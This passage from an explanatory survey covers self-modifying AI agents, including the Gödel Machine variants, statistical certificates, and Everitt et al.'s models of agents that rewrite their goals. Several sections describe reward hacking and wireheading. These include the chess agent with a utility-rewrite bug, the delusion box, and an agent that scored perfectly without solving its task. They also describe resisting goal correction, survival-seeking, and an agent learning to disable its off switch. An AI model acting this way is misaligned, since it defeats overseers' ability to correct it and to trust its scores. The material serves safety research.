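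This is good evidence that Löb's theorem was no longer the main obstacle for this design. The remaining work was mostly proving that a program does what it should, which is ordinary but slow. The estimate of four person-years is much weaker evidence, since the project had already been harder than its leaders expected.

### Changes that nobody can prove are good

Another objection is that many useful changes have no proof at all, so more labour wouldn't help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a new testing tool for a coding agent built on a language model. The tool ought to help, but it may confuse an agent whose model learned to work in another way. Whether it helps depends on the model's training and on the task, and nobody has axioms for those.

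This is a serious problem for Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which has to prove that each rewrite is an improvement. It is less serious for the operating system, which only needs a proof that an update never overwrites the file. Its owners can test whether the update is any good. But separating proof from testing in this way works only for safety properties that someone can state exactly. In their talk, Kumar and Fallenstein listed the need for such specifications as an open problem.

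The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with tests. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and the surrounding code, including prompts, tools and working procedures. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent then takes a programming test. The system adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. The system is more likely to pick parents with high scores and few offspring, but it can pick any agent in the archive.

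Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two sets of programming problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot. They also tried the agent from the SWE-bench run with different language models:

| Test | Tasks solved by the first agent | Tasks solved by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
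| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

Two comparison runs did worse. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon slowed. In the other, there was no archive and each change built on the latest working version, so one bad change made later improvements harder. Two agents in the line that led to the best SWE-bench result scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended that line.

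The last two rows of the table show a weakness of testing. The gain was 24 percentage points on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only 16.5 on the full set. When a system picks the best of many agents by their scores on a few tasks, some of the winner's lead is likely to be luck. A score can also fail to measure the intended problem at all. In a side experiment, one agent got a perfect score without solving the problem.

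### Certificates in place of proofs

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in the since-revised preprint *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose a standard for accepting self-modifications that falls between a proof and a test score. Their system can use any method to search for candidate versions. It then stops changing the chosen candidate and compares it with the current version on fresh examples. It installs the candidate only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough.

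The required strength increases with every attempt. Let $\alpha_k$ be the highest allowed probability of accepting the $k$-th candidate if it isn't an improvement. If these probabilities add up to at most $\delta$, then the probability of *ever* accepting such a candidate is at most $\delta$. One suitable choice is

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

With $\delta=5\%$, the first attempt may use 2.5%, the second about 0.8% and the third about 0.4%, and the total stays within 5% however many attempts there are.

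This approach requires many tests. Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many are enough for one simple type of certificate. If a candidate solves 5 percentage points more tasks than the current version, it needs about 9,500 paired tests for a 90% chance of being accepted at the first attempt, and about 14,700 at the tenth. For a gain of 1 point, it needs about 236,000 at the first attempt. Better certificates may need fewer, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's search on SWE-bench never tested an agent on more than 200 tasks.

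In the clearest experiment, the system adjusts a setting of a program for numerical integration, and the true effect of every change is known. The experiment consisted of 2,000 runs with 40 proposals each. When the system accepted any candidate that did better in eight quick tests, it made at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the runs. With certificates, it never made such a change, and its final success rate was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% without them. Using certificates took about 8.9 times as many tests.

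The benefit seems to come from careful testing rather than from the shrinking $\alpha_k$. In the same experiment, a constant limit of 5% per attempt also led to no bad changes, and it needed fewer tests. In simulations, the shrinking limits reduced the share of runs with a mistake from 3–4% to about 0.2%. But nearly all the mistakes they prevented were changes with no effect, and the system performed worse because it rejected more good changes.

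Wu and colleagues also prove that the expected number of accepted changes is finite if a fixed bound limits how strongly the evidence from any one attempt can favour a candidate. A system with fixed testing capacity can therefore run out of approvals, much as an agent on the descending chain runs out of levels.

#### Agents that produce their own test data

The guarantee assumes that the fresh examples come from a fixed source, which may be false for an agent whose changes affect which tasks it meets. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) adds a correction for this effect but leaves open whether the combined method is safe. In single runs with the full system, one language model solved 28 of 52 SWE-bench tasks instead of 24, and another solved 34 instead of 29. But these runs left out the certificate check for changes to the agent's code because it took too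 long, so the gains are not evidence that the check works.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study a different danger, which is that an agent learns to solve tasks it used to fail and gets worse at the others. Let $Z$ be the agent's failure rate and $L$ the part of the overall gain that comes from failed tasks. If the average change on the other tasks is at most $d$, then

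$$\text{overall gain}\ \ge\ L-(1-Z)\,d$$

For an agent that fails 20% of the time, with $d=0.05$, the gain from failed tasks has to exceed 0.04. The rule treats the whole permitted change as a loss, which limits how far the agent can improve. Suppose the agent improves until it fails only 5% of the time, and measurement errors add up to 0.03. The rule can approve changes only while the average reward is below $1-0.95\times0.05-0.03\approx0.92$, so it can't approve any for this agent, whose average reward is already 0.95. Cai and colleagues avoid this limit with a second rule that measures each candidate's actual losses, but smaller gains still tend to need more tests.

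#### What tests leave out

A proof about the operating system would cover every situation in which it might overwrite the file, whereas a certificate concerns an average over the examples it draws on. If a program passed 25,000 random tests without failing, one could only be fairly confident that it fails less than about once in 8,000 tries. That would be excellent for a coding agent but may not be good enough for a system that makes millions of decisions.

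Testing a new version's current performance also doesn't show how it will later modify itself. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the first change is a real improvement but leaves the agent unable to make another acceptable change. Schmidhuber's target theorem would cover this case, because it compares the whole future after a rewrite with the whole future without it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that tries to account for some of these later effects by judging an agent together with its descendants.

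Löb's theorem causes no trouble for any of these systems, because no version has to rely on another version's proofs. They avoid this partly by preventing versions from changing the process that judges them. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change how it manages its archive or picks parents, and Wu and colleagues require that no candidate can alter the tests, the certificates or the record of $\alpha_k$. The simple rule for the operating system is similar, since it accepts only updates that leave the update code unchanged. To replace the judging process, an agent would need more than a certificate from the old one. Wu and colleagues ask for a separate argument that the new process is valid.

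## Ideal, fallible and trained agents that can change themselves

Agents need proofs and tests because they cannot foresee everything a change to themselves will lead to. An ideal agent that could foresee it would pick the change with the best future. But a change can also replace the goal the agent uses to judge futures, so its designers have to decide which goal it should judge them by. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent that differ in how they judge futures, and only one of them reliably keeps pursuing its original goal.

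In this model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other chooses the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. The agent can install anything that has a name, such as any program it could write down, and it stays unchanged by choosing its current policy again. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before.

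### Three ways to value a rewrite

Let $h$ be the history so far, $a$ the action and $h'$ the history one step later. The agent has the policy $\pi$ and the utility function $u_t$, and the action installs $\pi_{t+1}$ or $u_{t+1}$. The three agents value an action as follows:

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big]$$

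$$Q^{\text{realistic}}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\big]$$

In each line, $V$ is the value of everything after this step, calculated by the same rule. The hedonistic agent judges each later step by the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant and realistic agents both use their present utility function throughout. The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will keep choosing the actions whatever it installs, while the realistic agent takes into account that the policy it installs will choose them.

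Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that each step is a whole game, a win is worth 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the agent wins 60% of its games. A utility of 1 at every step is then worth $1+0.9+0.81+\cdots=10$. With the new function, the agent would have no reason to prefer one move to another, so suppose it would win only 5% of its games.

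| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the rewrite | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | $0.6\times10=6$ | $1\times10=10$ | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | $0.6+0.9\times0.5=1.05$ | Refuses |

The realistic agent's 1.05 comes from the current game, which it still plays with its old policy, and the few later games it would win with its new one.

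The hedonistic agent's choice doesn't depend on these particular numbers, because the rewrite is worth exactly 10 to it in any world and nothing can be worth more. After the rewrite, it has no interest in chess, and in the worst case it cares only about staying switched on to keep receiving its perfect score.

The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself. It would have no reason to avoid a command that made a good chess move but also wrecked its own program. Everitt and colleagues expect agents built on a strict division between agent and world to be ignorant in this sense. AIXI is an example, since its formula assumes that it will choose all its own future actions.

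### What the realistic agent's theorem assumes

The main theorem shows that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs chooses actions that are just as good by the original utility function. Suppose the present policy is optimal, and a candidate would choose badly after some observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so installing the candidate has a lower expected value than keeping the present policy, and an optimal agent rejects it. Any policy it does install must therefore choose well after every observation, so the same argument applies at the next step.

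Bill Hibbard had proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but his agent changes itself only if the change is a strict improvement. Under that rule, an ignorant agent also leaves itself unchanged, since it never sees any change as a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way and show that a realistic agent still makes only harmless changes. For example, it may install a faster program that plays the same moves.

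The theorem assumes that the agent optimises perfectly and knows what every modification does. It also assumes that neither the agent's utility function nor its predictions about the world depend on which modifications it has made, so only its outward actions matter. This second assumption is close to the fairness assumption of Demski and colleagues, and the Precommitment game violates both. The theorem covers only situations that can arise from the agent's choices, so a later policy may contain terrible instructions for situations it will never reach.

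Löb's theorem causes no trouble here because the model gives the realistic agent the value of every candidate successor over the whole future, including all the later candidates it might install. A robot that had to work out these values with limited computing power would face the Löbian obstacle again, at least if it insisted on proof. Designers can therefore learn from the result which quantity an agent should maximise, but not how the agent could calculate it.

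A realistic agent also protects goals that its designers got wrong. If they want to correct a mistake in $u_1$, the agent will resist, because a corrected successor would score lower on the original $u_1$. If the designers meant the utility function to change as the agent learned more about what people want, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove any code that makes it try new actions, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

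### Agents that can change their inputs

The chess agent could also cheat without changing its utility function, by altering the chess program to report a win after every move. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because the agent's utility still depends on what it observes, and it would observe only wins.

Orseau and Ring covered both kinds of change in two 2011 papers. *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* deals with agents whose actions can choose their next program. According to Everitt and colleagues, it discusses value functions equivalent to their realistic ones, so it agrees with their paper about how an agent should judge a rewrite. Everitt and colleagues add a comparison with agents that judge rewrites wrongly and a proof that every optimal policy is safe.

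The companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), does not give its agents the protection that Everitt and colleagues later gave theirs. It lets an agent modelled on AIXI use a "delusion box" to rewrite its own inputs however it chooses. It also lets the environment read and overwrite the agent's code, which makes the agent mortal. The paper then compares agents that seek reward, a goal, correct predictions or knowledge.

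Three of these agents misuse the delusion box. A reward-seeking agent can use it to show itself the highest possible reward, and an agent that wants its predictions to come true can feed itself something easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers would want. In one version, it gets more utility from observations it thought were less likely. Input it has written itself doesn't surprise it, so it has a reason not to use the box.

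If the reward-seeking agent is mortal and controls its own reward, it can get more only by receiving reward for longer, which requires its code to stay intact. Ring and Orseau find that under reasonable circumstances it behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. The hedonistic chess player may end up in the same position after rewriting its goal, even though it never touches its inputs.

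### Small mistakes and later versions

Perfect optimisation is the least realistic of these assumptions. One might hope that an agent that is nearly perfect would lose only a little by changing itself. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use the same model to show that this depends on what is wrong with the agent. They consider four imperfections:

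- An $\epsilon$-optimiser sometimes makes choices that are not the best, but its choices cost it at most $\epsilon$ in expected value.
- An $\epsilon$-misaligned agent has a utility function that is wrong by up to $\epsilon$ at each step.
- An $\epsilon$-ignorant agent has slightly wrong beliefs. The probability it gives to any set of possible next observations is off by at most $\epsilon$.
- An impatient agent discounts the future more heavily than it should.

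They measure the damage at step $t$ by comparing what the agent could still achieve from that point with what it will achieve. The table shows the worst case. In the first three rows $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the most an agent could lose is 10.

| Imperfection | Largest expected loss at step $t$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | $\min\left(\dfrac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \dfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ | With $\epsilon=0.1$: 0.1 at step 1, 10 from step 45 |
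| Wrong utility function | $\dfrac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | With $\epsilon=0.01$: 0.2 at every step |
| Wrong beliefs | $\dfrac{2}{1-\gamma}-\dfrac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$ | With $\epsilon=0.01$: about 1.65 at every step |
| Impatience | Depends on both discount factors | 0.9 instead of 0.99: about 87 out of 100 at every step |

Only the loss from imperfect choices grows with time, and it grows exponentially until nothing is left to lose.

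#### A chain of programs that stops working

Suppose the parcel robot can earn a utility of 1 per step by sorting, with $\gamma=0.9$. It tolerates mistakes that reduce its total discounted utility by up to 0.1, which is 1% of the maximum. At each step, its current program installs the program for the next step. The first 44 programs sort parcels, but the 45th and all later ones do nothing.

Seen from the first step, the lost parcels are worth $10\times0.9^{44}\approx0.097$, so the first program is within its tolerance. But at each later step the idle period is closer, and the loss looks bigger:

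| Step | Loss as judged at that step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.097 |
| 23 | 0.98 |
| 34 | 3.14 |
| 45 | 10 |

This is almost as bad as the formula allows. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1, and the agent accepts any loss up to $\epsilon$, so it may accept a loss of up to $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$ at step $t$. A single mistake is enough if the loss comes late, and the agent that makes it can hand over control to programs that don't apply the same standards.

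Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. If the tolerance is always 1% of the most the agent could earn, the formula allows a total loss from step 460 when $\gamma$ is 0.99, from step 45 when it is 0.9, and from step 8 when it is 0.5. Discounting prevented endless waiting in the button game, but here it means that later losses barely affect the discounted total. This doesn't matter to designers who really do care that little about later steps, but Tětek and colleagues have in mind designers who care about the long run and discount only to make the calculation manageable.

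They conclude that the ability to self-modify causes the decline. This is true only if a fixed agent is defined as one whose decision procedure keeps its mistakes below $\epsilon$ in *every* situation it reaches. Without that requirement, a fixed policy could also contain the instruction "sort for 44 steps, then stop", and it would do exactly as badly. An agent that can replace its decision procedure is guaranteed to keep its mistakes below $\epsilon$ only for its first choice.

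#### Why the other imperfections stay the same size

The misaligned, ignorant and impatient agents all optimise perfectly, but for slightly the wrong thing. By their own standards they are realistic agents, so Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies to them, and they install only successors that do equally well by the same utility function, beliefs and discount. A successor at step 100 is therefore wrong in the same way and to the same degree as the first program.

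An error that stays the same size can still cause a large loss of value. Suppose the right discount factor is 0.99 but the robot uses 0.9. It can either sort for seven steps and then never again, or wait for seven steps and then sort forever. The robot values these options at 5.2 and 4.8, so it chooses the first. With the right discount factor, they are worth about 6.8 and 93.2.

These worst cases rule out a general guarantee for agents that are only close to optimal, but Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will decline like this. Their model lets the agent make any change at any time, and nobody can step in to repair it. The model also caps the size of mistakes instead of making large ones rare, and they suggest studying random mistakes next.

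### Whisky and gold

An agent that learns by trial and error usually makes some random moves on purpose, because it might otherwise never discover a better option. So it already departs from its own best policy, and something in its world could make it do so more often. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this, one of nine grid worlds for studying eight safety problems in reinforcement learning (training by reward).

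The grid is six squares wide and three high. The agent moves one square at a time and loses 1 point per step. Reaching the gold earns 50 points and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 100 steps. A flask of whisky is in the way and is worth 5 points, but drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so nine moves in ten are random. Since a random move can go in any of four directions, the agent then moves in its intended direction only about a third of the time. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky.

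Suppose the gold is five moves away through the whisky and seven moves away by a detour. An agent that could drink and still walk straight would get $50+5-5=50$ points, against $50-7=43$ for the detour. But if the drunk agent takes 40 moves to reach the gold, it gets only $50+5-40=15$ points. Drinking gives a higher score than the detour only if the agent reaches the gold in fewer than 12 moves on average, and Leike and colleagues designed the whisky to make it take much longer.

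#### Two ways to learn from a random move

Leike and colleagues trained a learner called Rainbow, which improves on DQN, an earlier method that trains a neural network to estimate the value of each move. They ran it with two different rules for updating the estimates. After a move that earns $r$ and leads to the situation $s'$, the rules push the estimate towards these targets:

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa:}\quad r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{actual}})$$

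Q-learning assumes that the agent will make the best available move next, so it learns the value of the best policy even while the agent follows another. This makes it an "off-policy" method. Sarsa is "on-policy" because it uses the move the agent actually makes next, even a random one, and so learns the value of the policy the agent follows.

| Learner | Result |
|---|---|
| Rainbow with Q-learning | Drinks the whisky and gets less reward |
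| Rainbow with Sarsa | Learns to walk round the whisky |
| A2C, an on-policy learner | No meaningful test, because it has no exploration rate of this kind |

The Q-learning agent makes many random moves while drunk, but after each one it updates its estimates as if it would play perfectly from its new square onward. It therefore values a drunk agent's position as highly as a sober one's, and the drink adds 5 points. Sarsa's estimates include the random moves still to come, so they fall after a drink.

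AIXI, which takes a maximum at every future step, differs from Wyeth's self-reflective version in the same way. Q-learning makes the same mistake as Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent, because it values the drink as if its current policy would stay in control.

The result depends on the details of training. Each run lasted a million steps, and Leike and colleagues kept the exploration rate at 0.2 before the drink, whereas in the other grids it fell gradually to 0.01. They also switched off a standard feature of Rainbow that includes the actual rewards from several consecutive moves in its estimates. When the estimates included rewards from three moves, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. The experiment therefore shows how a pure form of Q-learning behaves, and even in 2017 a small change to the learner was enough to prevent that behavior.

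#### The off switch

It is sometimes useful for an agent to ignore its own random moves. In another of the grids, the route to the goal crosses a square where the agent has a 50% chance of being stuck for the rest of the episode, which represents a human operator using an off switch. The agent can disable the switch by taking a longer route over a button, but Leike and colleagues want it to leave the button alone. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow with Q-learning ignored the interruptions after Leike and colleagues made it learn from the move the switch forced on it instead of the one it had chosen.

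An agent that expects its later behaviour to change has a reason to prevent the change, whether whisky or an operator would cause it. The realistic agent resists having its goal corrected for this reason. Q-learning doesn't resist correction because it ignores such changes altogether, but this also leads it to drink the whisky. Leike and colleagues asked for off-policy learners that would be robust to limited self-modification. Such a learner would also have to distinguish damage from legitimate correction, which neither update rule does.

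#### Later versions of the grid

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) adapted the test to a wider range of learners. In the original, the whisky changed the agent's exploration rate, so the test couldn't be used on A2C, which has none. In the new version, the environment replaces 90% of the agent's moves with random ones after it drinks the whisky. The grid is also smaller, at four squares by two. Because a random walker would soon find the gold in such a small space, the random moves are biased away from it.

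More recent work tests agents built on language models in the grid. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes it in a new study of the whole set. A language model may know from its training text that whisky impairs judgement, so it could avoid the flask without learning anything from the game. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) removes that hint by calling the whisky an "item" worth 5 points and never mentioning random moves. The agent has to learn from experience that the item is dangerous. The experiment also includes versions of the safety problems set in office tasks, such as moving a database.

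In the 2017 test, Sarsa and Q-learning differed in how they valued a known effect, whereas in these newer tests a language-model agent given a neutral label first has to discover that there is an effect. The whisky is still a very mild kind of self-modification, because it changes how often the agent follows its policy but not the policy, the goal or the learning rule.

### Changes that ruin later learning

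Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, consider agents that can change how they learn. They study, one at a time, five parts an agent might rewrite: its learning algorithm, the family of hypotheses it can choose from, its architecture, the machine it runs on, and the rule by which it approves changes. A journal published the work in 2026 as *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*.

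Suppose the parcel robot predicts sorting time from weight and has ten measurements. If it can only fit straight lines, it will miss most of the points by a little. If it rewrites itself to allow curves of degree nine, it can fit all ten points exactly, but the curve may swing wildly between them and give a bad estimate of the eleventh parcel's sorting time. An agent that approves any rewrite that improves the fit, or that values flexibility for its own sake, can keep rewriting itself to allow more flexible curves with every new batch of data.

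Learning theorists measure the flexibility of a family of yes-or-no rules by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of examples for which the family has a rule to match every possible labelling. The family "call a parcel heavy if it weighs more than $w$" has VC dimension 1, because no choice of $w$ can label a light parcel heavy and a heavier one not. For a family $\mathcal H$ with a finite VC dimension, a known number of examples is enough to learn well whatever the source of the data. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps such a guarantee exactly when

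$$\sup_{\mathcal H\ \text{reachable}}\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H)<\infty$$

The reachable families are those that the agent's own approval rule could lead it to. A single limit has to cover all of them, because a series of finite families can still grow without end. Changes to the architecture matter only through the families they make available, so the same condition applies to them.

#### Two gates

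Their remedy is to require every change to pass two checks, which they call gates. The new version's family must stay below a fixed limit on flexibility, and its error on separate test data must satisfy

$$\text{new error}\ \le\ \text{old error}-(2\varepsilon_V+\tau)$$

Here $\varepsilon_V$ is the most by which a measured error is likely to differ from the true one. The factor of 2 is needed because both measurements could be off by that much in opposite directions. The true improvement is then at least $\tau$. Since errors lie between 0 and 1, the agent can make at most $1/\tau$ changes, or 100 if $\tau$ is 0.01.

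Wu and colleagues' certificates require fresh examples for every candidate. With the two gates, an agent can reuse the same test data repeatedly, as long as it fixed the limit, the thresholds and the overall family of hypotheses before seeing the data. But $\varepsilon_V$ has to cover the whole family at once, so a flexible agent needs a lot of test data to get any change approved. Halving $\varepsilon_V$ takes about four times as many examples.

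In Wang and colleagues' experiments, an agent with both gates accepted a few early changes and then settled at a low error on new data. Agents that pursued utility without a limit kept changing themselves, and their error on new data rose. The paper's mathematical results, like Wu and colleagues' certificates, rely on all the data coming from one fixed source.

An agent can also lose the guarantee and still learn. The guarantee covers every possible source of data, including the most awkward, and an agent may do well without it on the data it meets. For common neural networks, the limit that Wang and colleagues suggest grows slightly faster than the number of adjustable weights, so a strict limit would exclude very large networks unless the agent had an enormous amount of data.

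#### A weaker reason for comfort

The approval rule in this model depends only on the *immediate* gain in utility. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would reject the same changes if it could foresee that they would make it learn badly later. But it is hard for an agent to predict how well it will learn from data it hasn't seen, and an agent that could do so would have less need to learn.

This result matters most for Tětek and colleagues' reassuring finding that their ignorant agent never gets worse. That finding depends on the assumption that the agent's beliefs stay within $\epsilon$ of the truth in every situation. An agent that has to learn its beliefs can rewrite itself so that its later beliefs are much further off. Its ignorance can then grow over time, as the loss from imperfect choices does, but for a different reason.

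The position paper *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent that has damaged its ability to learn from limited data may also fail to learn properly from human corrections, because training with human feedback is itself a form of learning. Unlike the realistic agent, which resists correction because it wants to keep its goal, this agent might accept every correction and still fail to apply it to the next case. Because the paper bases its argument on Wang and colleagues' theory, it too shows only that the agent could lose a guarantee of learning, not that it would actually fail to learn.

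A gate provides only limited protection against such a failure. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* points out that when the underlying language model is fixed, a gate can only select among things the model already does. If the model makes the same mistake every time, every candidate will contain it, and rejecting them all leaves the agent unchanged.
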